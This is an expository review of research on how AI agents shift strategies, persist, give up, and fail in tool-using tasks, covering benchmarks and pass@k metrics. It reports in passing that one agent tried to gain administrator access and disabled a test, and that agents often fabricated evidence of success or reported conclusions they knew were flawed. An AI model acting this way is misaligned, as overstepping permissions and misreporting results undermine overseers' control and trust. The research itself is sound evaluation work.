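Language models have had mixed results on tasks in which the rule changes partway through. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all but one of the models found the first rule in fewer rounds than people did. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), the models were told that the rule would change, but their perseverative errors, which come from still following the old rule, did not decline as they spent longer under a new one. The two findings are compatible because finding the first rule doesn't require giving up an old one.

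### When the working tools change

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card test for agents with their scaffolds. In the main experiment, an agent handles 90 requests in one session, such as finding a time for two people to meet and drafting a message about it. The agent has 15 tools for looking up a free slot, divided into three groups of five (A, B and C). All 15 take the same inputs, but only one group works at a time, and tools in the other groups return a failure with no explanation.

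Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three branches: A works again, B keeps working, or C works for the first time. The two branches where the working group changes split again 25 requests later. Because the branches share a history, comparing them isolates the effect of the change.

The target share is the fraction of lookup calls that go to the working group. Ye's main measure, Φ, is the product of the target shares from every stretch after the first change, so shares of 0.8 and 0.5 give a Φ of 0.4. Completion is less strict. A request counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working lookup tool and the necessary supporting tools, and takes no forbidden action, no matter how many failing tools it also calls.

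Ye ran 16 of these branching sessions per model in Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold. The table covers the 25 requests after the first branching point.

| Model | Completion when B goes on working | Completion when A works again | Completion when C works for the first time | Requests in the C branch with no call to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 34% |
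| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

All four models did worst when they had to find a group that had never worked before. In that branch, GPT-5.5 had a Φ of 0.14, compared with 0.38 for DeepSeek, but completed many more requests. It sent a quarter of its lookup calls to C, the working group, because it often tried all three groups. This is sensible when tools fail without notice and extra calls use few resources. Its low Φ therefore reflects hedging rather than an inability to find the working group.

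Missing the working group altogether is worse, but it isn't always perseveration, because an agent can only persist in a habit it has formed. DeepSeek had formed one in 12 of 16 sessions, sending at least 80% of its lookup calls to B by the end of B's turn. When it later missed C in those sessions, it always went back to B, which is classic perseveration. MiMo had settled on B in only 2 of 16 sessions, so Ye attributes its failures to trouble forming a routine rather than leaving one.

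In one DeepSeek session, the agent used only group A. When its lookups failed, it took a meeting time from a supporting tool, wrote the draft and finished. Ye's software marked the request as incomplete. But the agent could produce a plausible draft without a working lookup tool, so it may have had little reason to search for one.

Ye tested whether the bare failure notices explained the result by replacing them with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. This barely changed Φ for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, although the comparison used only five and four new sessions, respectively. The word "temporarily" gives an agent some reason to return to the tool, so a message about a permanent failure would have been a better test.

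The scaffold doesn't seem to explain the differences between models either. In pi, another open-source scaffold, DeepSeek missed the working group in 72% of requests after a change to B and 75% after a change to C, while GPT-5.5 never missed it. Ye ran only four sessions per model there, but each of the three models tested kept the pattern it had shown in Hermes.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Ye added a general policy to the prompt, telling the model to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to change groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's Φ rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, and both stopped missing group C. The policy didn't identify the working group, so DeepSeek's rigidity was a habit rather than a limit. The same prompt raised Φ only slightly for MiMo (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini (0.25 to 0.32). This is some evidence of a limit in those two models, but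 trying a single prompt is not a thorough way to elicit the ability.

The wording of the tool descriptions also affected how widely agents searched. In two other sets of tasks, Ye described the groups either as rival providers or as parts of one service. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents used fewer groups per request under the "rival" wording. For Gemini, this mostly meant settling on a group that didn't work.

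### Leaving a good approach too soon

Reasoning models can also fail by changing approach too often. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning, often marking a change of approach with a word such as "alternatively". On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, wrong answers contained several times as many changes of approach as right ones. The researchers call abandoning promising lines of reasoning "underthinking", and they also apply the term to models that write "I give up" partway through a puzzle.

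The researchers recognise that frequent switching could instead mean that the model doesn't understand the problem and is trying one hopeless idea after another. To test this, they split each wrong answer into its lines of reasoning and gave each line to two other models, along with the correct final answer. A line counted as correct if either model was fully confident that it could lead to the right answer. More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct line.

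That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a check on 90 examples, the judging method wrongly accepted about 18% of the bad lines. If such errors were independent, a wrong answer with six bad lines would have a 70% chance of having at least one accepted (1 − 0.818⁶ ≈ 0.70). Also, the original model might be unable to complete a line that another model could.

Wang and colleagues measure the waste with an underthinking score, which averages 1 − T̂/T over wrong answers. T is the answer's length in tokens, and T̂ is the length up to the end of the first correct line of reasoning. In one answer, the first line of reasoning was promising and ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the answer scores about 0.95. An answer with no correct line of reasoning scores zero, because the researchers attribute the failure to a lack of understanding.

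The better evidence comes from discouraging switches and seeing whether accuracy improves. For the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, the researchers lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively", cutting their odds about twentyfold. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than half as many switching words, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Prompting it to complete every idea didn't help.

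Excessive switching therefore caused some of QwQ's failures, but penalizing every switch removed fewer than one in ten of them. Most of the rest may have had other causes, and the penalty also discourages useful switches. *SmartSwitch* (2025) attributes the problem to hasty and frequent switching, not to switching itself. *SteadyThought* (2026) trains models to stay with promising lines of reasoning while leaving them free to abandon others.

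Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for something similar in agents' tool calls, using data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times each. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. These failures don't show that the task was beyond the model, so Lee asked what the failed runs did differently.

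Lee defined the usual path for a task as the set of tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Adherence is the Jaccard similarity between that set and the tools an agent used. Adherence was 0.060 higher on average in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task. After a call to a tool outside the set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it. Lee concludes that agents drift off the path gradually and that the drift causes failure.

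The comparison rules out differences in ability and task difficulty as explanations, but trouble during a run could still cause both the unusual tool calls and the failure. Lee acknowledges that a factor of this kind could be at work. The difference in adherence was not statistically detectable in the first half of the runs. Lee takes this as a sign of gradual drift, but it is also consistent with agents using unusual tools only after they hit an obstacle.

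Things other than switching also affect the measure. An agent that never reaches the final step doesn't call the tools for that step, which lowers its adherence even if it never changed its approach. Two calls in a row to the same unusual tool count as two departures, although the agent may have changed its approach only once.

In one of Lee's examples, a failed run matched a successful one for five steps, until the agent switched to a different tool for fetching web pages. It then made 32 more calls off the usual path and never wrote the required file. The agent both changed strategy and persisted, so neither label fully describes the run. Lee also found that agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run succeeded, so a retry alone is weak evidence that a run will fail.

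### Research agents that fail both ways

*Deep Research* (February 2025), by the research company FutureSearch, describes two cases in which web research agents made opposite mistakes. The first task was to find the original source of a claim about a shortage of cybersecurity workers. The claim cited data from a site called CyberSeek. OpenAI's agent failed to read the site's interactive map, gave up, and named the claim itself as the source. Perplexity's agent kept going and found the right answer, the labour-market data company Lightcast.

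The second task was to find the UK's total excess deaths per million people by the end of 2023, according to the website Our World in Data. This time Perplexity's agent was too persistent. It ran variants of the same search six times and kept finding the same four or five sources. These pointed to an interactive graph and its dataset, but the agent found no way to read either. OpenAI's agent noticed that posts by the site's authors might help, but didn't look at them.

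Perplexity's agent succeeded by persisting on one task and failed by persisting on the other, so a general score for persistence would be of little use. The scaffold may also have contributed to the second failure. An agent without a tool for reading interactive graphs has to get the data another way, and FutureSearch notes that the raw data was also available on GitHub. These are single examples, so they can't show how often either agent makes such mistakes.

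In FutureSearch's later benchmark, *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) tested models on 89 research tasks and used an AI model to look for mistakes in runs by six agents. The agent using DeepSeek-R1 repeated a tool call in 4.4% of its steps, compared with 29.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. But it took about four steps per run, while the others took 10 to 14, so it had much less opportunity to repeat anything. The researchers describe it as especially prone to settling for the first adequate answer.

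Repetition was also a weak predictor of the score. In a statistical model with three kinds of mistake, forgetting earlier information was significantly linked to lower scores, but repeated tool calls were not. Together, the three explained only about 9% of the variation in scores.

Bosse and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions to a few sentences, and they limit their conclusions to agents prompted this lightly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 wrote that the necessary data was unavailable and returned a guess without searching. This is evidence of what the agent tends to do when it isn't asked to be thorough, but it doesn't show what the agent could have found by searching.

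### A new action or a new diagnosis?

Counting how often an agent changes strategy doesn't show whether it has reconsidered what went wrong. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, uses separate labels for retrying the same action, changing its parameters, changing tools and abandoning the approach. These labels record how much the agent's behaviour changed, but an agent can change tools and still be acting on the same mistaken belief.

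*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), a paper on coding agents, sets a stricter standard. Under its instructions, evaluators count a change as substantive if the agent revises its hypothesis or plan based on what it has observed. They don't count small variations or a change of tool that keeps "the same ineffective intent". By this standard, an agent doesn't change strategy when it tries a second installer for the same incompatible package, but it does when it installs a newer Python and reruns its original command, even though the command is identical.

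Three observable marks help to identify a real reassessment:

1. The agent names the assumption that may have failed, such as "this machine's Python may be too old for version 3".
2. It runs a test that could prove the new explanation wrong. It might compare the installed Python with the package's stated requirement, because if the two are compatible, the explanation is false.
3. It acts on the result, by changing the Python or the package version if the explanation holds and by looking for another cause if it doesn't.

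An agent can easily name an assumption and may then do nothing about it, as when OpenAI's agent thought of checking the authors' posts but didn't. If an agent tries a new action without testing the assumption, it may succeed only by luck. Testing matters most after a long series of repairs, and *Failure as a Process* (2026) likewise recommends that coding agents confirm a diagnosis before continuing, so that they don't keep repairing the wrong problem.

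An agent can also succeed without diagnosing the problem. Under Ye's added policy, DeepSeek dealt with one change by trying a tool from group B, then one from A, then one from C, and staying with C. It never suggested why the others had failed. Trial and error was enough with three groups, but it would be much less useful against a fault with hundreds of possible causes.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) looked for signs like these in agents working on scientific problems, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. An AI model labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief in each trajectory and linked the related ones. Its labels agreed with human labels about 96% of the time on a sample of 25 trajectories. In 53% of trajectories, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. In 68%,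 it gathered a result but didn't use it. The agent changed a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of trajectories.

These percentages are not failure rates. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct may never meet contrary evidence, so it has no reason to revise the hypothesis. A trajectory also counts towards the 68% even if the agent overlooks only one result among many. Unused evidence was most common (82%) in tasks with a well-defined procedure, where agents generally did well, and least common (60%) in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses. An evaluator needs to know whether the overlooked result should have changed the agent's mind.

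A log also can't show a belief that the agent never wrote down. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that worked from a plan spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The paper counts only explicit updates, so the agent may have changed its mind without recording it. The second and third marks are more reliable for such agents because they can be seen in the agent's actions.

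A controlled experiment can separate an agent's trouble diagnosing a problem from its trouble fixing it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that an agent had solved and identified assumptions the solution relied on, such as being able to write to a certain folder. They then broke one assumption without telling the agent. They kept a modified task only if the old reference solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 could solve it at least once.

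On one set of 140 tasks, average success across seven models fell from 84% to 53%. A higher score on the original tasks did not guarantee a smaller drop. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%.

Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions described the change but not how to handle it. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the modified ones, and 70% of the modified ones when told what has changed. Telling the agent recovers 20 of the 30 lost points, which suggests most of the loss came from failing to identify the change. The other 10 points could reflect trouble working out how to handle the change, or just the extra work the modified tasks require.

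In the experiment, telling agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss. The trajectories indicate that agents often encountered evidence of the change but didn't work out what it meant, and that weaker agents more often repeated failed approaches and stopped early. Agents could often use a diagnosis they had not reached themselves, so the results support a narrower claim than "the agent cannot adapt".

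### When stopping is justified

Sometimes no change of strategy will help, because the agent lacks a permission or resource that only someone else can provide. *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that a legitimate task can become impossible or harmful after work has begun, so the decision to stop may depend on what the agent discovers along the way.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ImpasseBench, a benchmark for distinguishing justified stopping from giving up too soon. They introduced faults into the working environment of 102 solvable software repairs. Some faults were permanent barriers, some prevented only the final testing, and others cleared when the agent retried. For each lasting fault, they specified what an agent must see and try before it has enough evidence to respond properly.

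In one task, the files that needed repair were read-only and belonged to the system administrator. By its fifth step, the agent had failed to edit the files, checked who owned them, and failed to change their permissions. That was enough to justify asking for help, but the agent kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access, disabled a test, and stopped only when its budget ran out.

The same criteria apply to the failed installation. Suppose the user needs version 3, which requires a newer Python.

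| What the agent does | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Stops after one failed command without looking for the cause | Premature |
| Finds that Python is too old, could upgrade it, but stops | Premature |
| Finds that Python is too old, cannot get permission to upgrade it or use another copy, and reports this | Justified |
| Learns all of this and then tries 40 more install commands | Too persistent |

Across eight model configurations, agents that needed outside help collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, but about a third of runs still used the full 80-step budget. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that, on impossible tasks, agents that failed to recognise the problem used two to five times as many tokens as they would have by stopping early.

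"Enough evidence" here means only that the evidence appeared in the record; the agent may not have understood it. But when Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Before this, an agent could stop only by submitting the task as complete and marking the result as unverified, which may have seemed wrong for a task it had not done. Most of the excess persistence therefore came from the scaffold and the agents' habits, not from an inability to recognise a barrier. The tool made almost no difference to one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it.

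The tool also led agents to hand off a few tasks where a retry would have worked. The benchmark includes faults that clear by themselves because an evaluator who rewarded every early stop would miss these mistakes.

An agent may also stop when nothing is blocking it, because it has run out of ideas. To find out whether it gave up too soon, an evaluator can resume the run by telling the agent to continue, without hinting at the solution, and compare the result with fresh runs. If the agent often succeeds after being told to continue, it had abandoned a task it could do. If it tries varied approaches, tests its explanations and still fails, stopping may have been a fair judgement of its chances. The evidence for a capability limit would then come from those later failures, not from the decision to stop.

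## At what point was the run lost, and did the agent have what it needed?

An agent may make the mistake that loses the task long before it gives up or runs out of steps. *Failure as a Process*, a July 2026 study of command-line agents, traced this mistake in 1,184 failed runs and examined whether the agent already had the information to avoid it. The study also covers 610 successful runs.

The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose tests check only the final state of the machine. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 89 tasks in each of three scaffolds. They passed 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and scaffold, so the results describe much weaker agents than those of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the failed runs, and two human annotators read each run and decided the final labels.

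### Three moments in a failed run

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the step that, in hindsight, determined the run's failure, and it isn't necessarily the first mistake. Lock-in is the step after which they saw no recovery. The first visible sign is the first output that reveals a problem, such as an error message. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign, among runs that had one, at about step 16.

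In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. The decisive error came at step 2, when the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, which the annotators marked as lock-in, it had begun setting up the site in the wrong folder, and it then wrote every page there. The first visible sign of the problem came at step 23, when the agent tried to add its work to the repository and Git returned an error because the folder was not a repository.

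A successful change of folder also prints nothing, so the lack of output didn't show whether the change had worked. The agent could have checked at step 3 by running `pwd`, which prints the current folder.

Measured run by run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. There was no gap in 39% of failed runs, and a gap of more than ten steps in 20%. The medians for the two events are about five steps apart, which overstates how long agents usually had to recover.

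A run can still be recoverable after lock-in. In the website run, the agent could presumably have found the repository at step 23 and copied its pages there. Suppose an agent has made a mistake with 15 steps left and has a 10% chance of noticing and fixing it at each step. It will never fix the mistake in 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of such runs. Annotators who read those failures would see no recovery and might mark lock-in at the mistake, even though the agent had the same chance of recovering at every later step. To find out whether a run was lost at a given step, an evaluator would have to restart it from that step several times.

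### What agents did after lock-in

The annotators also recorded what each agent spent most of its remaining steps doing. "Wasted steps" in the table are all steps agents took after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
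| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents tried to fix the wrong problem in more runs than they repeated one approach, so counting loops would miss much of the wasted effort.

Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, which is more than the table suggests because fabrication sometimes accompanied another main behaviour. Of this fabrication, 84% began at or after lock-in, and the paper concludes that fabrication is a response to failure, not its cause. This is plausible, but the timing depends partly on how annotators label lock-in. An agent that announces a false success has usually stopped working on the real problem, so annotators have good reason to place lock-in at or before that step.

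In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. A successful recovery took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for a failed attempt. Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible error signal (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one such signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

This comparison somewhat favors successful runs. For failed runs, the count stops at lock-in, but successful runs never lock in, so the agent has more time to respond. A response that works also prevents lock-in. Some gap would therefore appear even if agents reacted the same way in both groups, although 55 percentage points seems too large for these two effects to explain entirely.

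*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also found that successful runs fixed more of their errors, 72% on average compared with 38% in unsuccessful runs. The study examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 (52%) without help, typically within two or three steps. On tasks where every model made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%.

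A few of these recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps. *Failure as a Process* recommends that agents limit how long they spend on a repair. A limit would save many wasted steps, but it would also cut off some slow recoveries, so the recommendation calls for caution.

### Does a long run mean trouble?

Failed runs often end in long, fruitless repairs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested whether length itself is a sign of failure, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 bugs from real software projects. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But agents also took more steps on harder tasks, where they failed more often, so difficulty may explain some of the difference.

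When the researchers compared runs on the same task, the relationship reversed. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%).

An invented example with two agents and three tasks shows how both results can be true:

| Agent | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
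| Thorough agent | 25 steps, passes | 45 steps, passes | 65 steps, fails |
| Hasty agent | 20 steps, passes | 40 steps, fails | 60 steps, fails |

The thorough agent averages 35 steps when it passes and 65 when it fails, and the hasty agent averages 20 and 50. But on the medium task, the only one that one agent passes and the other fails, the successful run is longer.

Comparing runs on the same task removes the effect of difficulty, but the agents still differ, and stronger agents may take more steps for reasons unrelated to why they succeed. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether a longer run raises or lowers an agent's chances on a given task. A long run is therefore poor evidence of a capability limit.

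How agents used their steps was more informative. Agents that read more of the code before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), as did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). These habits hardly changed with the size of the fix a task required. They may reflect stronger models rather than cause success, since one agent solved 78% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on testing.

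All 19 agents failed to fix the same twelve bugs, even though each bug needed only a small change to one file. Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' attempts at each bug and found that the agents had always located the right file. One bug was in a plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution on certain screens. Whenever a user saved and reloaded a figure, the library stored the doubled value and then doubled it again. The correct three-line fix restores the original value before saving. The agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display.

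The researchers attribute ten of the twelve failures to poor judgement about which part of a program should change. That is a better candidate for a capability limit than a failure to find information, because the agent had the facts and still chose the wrong repair. However, when every agent fails a task, there is also reason to check the tests, as the flawed airline tasks in τ-bench showed. In one of the twelve cases, the agent was able to produce a correct fix, because it wrote one and then abandoned it.

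### Causes of the decisive error

*Failure as a Process* sorts decisive errors by what triggered them. It mainly distinguishes between errors the agent could have avoided with available information and errors that came from missing knowledge or skill.

| Category | Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Information available but misused (57.9%) | Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
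| | Neglected a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread an output or error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored evidence against an assumption | 4.1% |
| | Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Missing knowledge or skill (32.8%) | Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Met an external obstacle | 8.8% |
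| | Other | 0.6% |

The environment's share is probably higher across all runs, because the study left out those that ended abnormally, mostly because of faults in the infrastructure or the testing software. Misused information was the largest category for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, but its share varied. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 57% in one scaffold and 80% in another.

The paper infers that agents fail more often because they misuse available information than because they are incapable of the task, but "available" covers two different situations. In about 23% of failed runs, the information was already in the instructions or on the screen, and the agent neglected or misread it. In about 34%, the agent didn't yet have the information and failed to check something it could have checked, as when GPT-5 didn't confirm which folder it was in.

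The boundary between information and knowledge is also hard to draw. In one run that the paper classes as misused information, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a folder at a particular location. It began its command with `sudo`, which requests administrator rights, and received the message "sudo: not found", which means only that the `sudo` program is missing. The agent then ran a two-part command to create the folder and, if that worked, use `sudo` to add a group of users. It received the same message. Since the second part runs only if the first succeeds, the message was evidence that the folder now existed. But the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder elsewhere.

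If the model knows how such commands work, it overlooked what the message implied; otherwise, the failure belongs under missing knowledge. An evaluator could show the model the command and message in a fresh conversation and ask whether the folder exists. The paper's classification is more likely to be right if the model answers correctly.

We also need to compare the unverified assumptions in failed runs with those in successful ones. An agent makes many assumptions in a run and can't reasonably test them all. Most are probably true, and nobody notices them when the task succeeds. The annotators picked out the false ones after seeing how the run ended. We can't tell whether the failed agents were unusually careless or just unlucky without knowing how often successful agents leave equally doubtful assumptions unchecked.

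### Is failing to check a limit of its own?

Some researchers would call the same behaviour an inability. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 trajectories by seven models on four benchmarks. They sort failures by whether the agent planned or acted badly, did not monitor what was happening, or misjudged the outcome. They link each type to a skill, such as correcting oneself or keeping track of the state of a task, and attribute recurring failures to poor capabilities. They would presumably classify an agent that works for 20 steps in the wrong folder as failing to monitor its work.

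Part of the disagreement is about what a task requires. If it requires only knowing the right commands, GPT-5 may have been able to build the website. But any long task also requires the agent to notice its own mistakes, and an agent that can't do this has a capability limit, even if it knows every command. Classifying failures doesn't show whether the agent was unable to notice its mistakes or could have noticed them but didn't.

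Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, argue that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check their work against what they found and revise it. They had eight combinations of model and scaffold each carry out 100 research tasks, and used an AI judge to look for failures in the 800 runs. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own review but still reported the unrevised conclusion. In one run on forecasting heating and cooling demand, the agent recognised that its baseline, the simple method it was comparing against, was broken. The repair would have taken one line of code, but the agent didn't make it and opened its summary with a claim that depended on the broken baseline.

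Fei and colleagues attribute the deficit to the models because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But their design can't separate the effects of the two, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in their own scaffold. The researchers also say they did not test whether changes to the surrounding system would help.

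The most common failure Fei and colleagues report could be explained by habit at least as well as by inability, since the agent had already found the flaw. They suggest that the system could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. If agents then repaired their work, they would have lacked a requirement to act, not the ability. Fei and colleagues contrast this with an agent that never considers a second hypothesis, which leaves nothing in the record for an outside rule to enforce.

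For an agent that doesn't notice a mistake, the dispute turns on how much help it needs. An evaluator could restart the run just after the decisive error and give a little more information each time:

| Help given to the agent in the wrong folder | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| A general reminder to test doubtful assumptions | It can find the mistake but doesn't usually look for it |
| A bare message that something is wrong | It can locate and repair the mistake but doesn't detect it unaided |
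| The fact that it is outside the repository | It can use the fact but did not obtain it from weaker help |

If the agent still fails when it knows the fact, something else is missing. Each condition needs several runs and a comparison with runs in which the agent receives no message.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether it helps to tell coding agents only that their work failed verification. The agents were built on ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each worked through chains of 20 requests in which later requests built on its earlier code, and hidden tests checked every request. Agents completed 51% of the chains on average without the message, and 59% when they received it and had one chance to repair their work. Restarting from the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the message and not just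 from another try.

The message did not identify the mistake, so agents that recovered could find and fix it themselves once they knew there was one. But more than half of the missed mistakes remained after the repair attempt, so detection was not the only problem. Telling agents which tests had failed led to more repairs. Four of the models also did no better in three other scaffolds and failed at largely the same requests. This is stronger evidence for attributing such a weakness to the models than Fei and colleagues have.

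The same researchers asked models whether finished code was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some accepted most of the wrong code, and others rejected about half of the correct code. The models were explicitly told to judge the code, so forgetting to check can't explain the result. But the wrong code had been submitted as finished by another run, so its errors were probably harder to spot than typical ones. A model that misses them might still notice simpler mistakes, such as working in the wrong folder.

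Agents also generally check their completed work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied runs by ten agents on a later version of Terminal-Bench. They located the first complete solution in each run, replayed the run to that point, and graded the solution. The agents then checked their solution in 99.5% of cases. These checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of the exposed errors.

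The stronger models were not better at detection in this sense. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its wrong solutions, compared with 70% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5 probably made subtler mistakes, since 49% of its first solutions were already correct, compared with 12% for Qwen. GPT-5.5 was much better at repair, fixing 75% of the errors its checks exposed, while Qwen fixed 24%. The detection figures cover only the first round of checking. GPT-5.5's success rate rose by 29 percentage points between its first and final solutions, but fixing the errors exposed in that round accounts for only about 19 of those points, so it must have corrected others later.

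These results weaken the idea that agents simply need to remember to check. But they concern finished solutions, and the decisive errors in *Failure as a Process* usually came early, when an agent might not think to test anything. That study offers some evidence that early mistakes are hard to notice, even for an observer not committed to the agent's plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs without knowing how they ended and judged whether each had already passed lock-in. It identified 18% of the runs that had passed lock-in when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also knew the main requirements.

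Other evidence suggests that agents could make better use of what they see. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. On Terminal-Bench, three models came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. When one of them, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned for longer, it used 46% of the solutions it discovered, up from 18%. This increase suggests that the low use reflected a disposition, not a fixed limit. But the experiment may not measure attention alone, because an agent might see a file labelled as the solution and leave it alone to avoid cheating.

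*TRACE*, a Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab project separate from the study of 10,000 trajectories, compares an agent's failed and successful runs to infer which capabilities it lacks, then trains it on exercises for each one. On customer service tasks, this raised a Qwen3 model's pass rate from about 33% to 47%, while an automatic search for better prompts raised it to 39.6%. Better prompts alone achieved nearly half of the improvement, so at least some of the original failures were not due to missing abilities. The remaining improvement is more consistent with a capability limit, although training can also make a model better at using a skill it already has.

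On present evidence, an agent's misuse of information may reflect a limit in its ability. The evidence for a limit is strongest for subtle errors in finished code, which models judge poorly even when asked to. An agent that never confirms which folder it is in may need only a general reminder, but one can't tell from the label "unverified assumption" whether anyone has tried one.

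## What do repeated runs and longer tasks reveal?

Someone has to read and interpret an agent's trajectory to decide whether the agent could have noticed its mistake. Repeated runs take much less judgement to assess, because each one either passes or fails. Unlike an average score, they can show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different tasks each time.

### Two agents that each score 50%

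Evaluators summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis tasks, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench. If an agent solves a task with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then for that task

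pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks.

Suppose two agents each pass half of their runs. One solves the same half of the tasks every time, while the other solves each task half the time.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving each task | 1 for half the tasks, 0 for the rest | 0.5 for every task |
| Score on single runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
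| pass^2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| pass@8 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

Extra runs don't change the steady agent's results. The erratic agent succeeds twice in a row on only a quarter of tasks (0.5²), but it almost never fails the same task eight times in a row (0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004).

Only the steady agent's results suggest fixed limits, because there are some tasks it never solves. The erratic agent can solve every task, so its failures are a problem of reliability. The difference between pass^2 and the square of the single-run score is the variance of p across tasks, and it measures how far an agent is from being erratic in this way. It is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the steady agent and zero for the erratic one.

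A high pass@k is weaker evidence of ability if an agent can guess the answer. An agent that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time.

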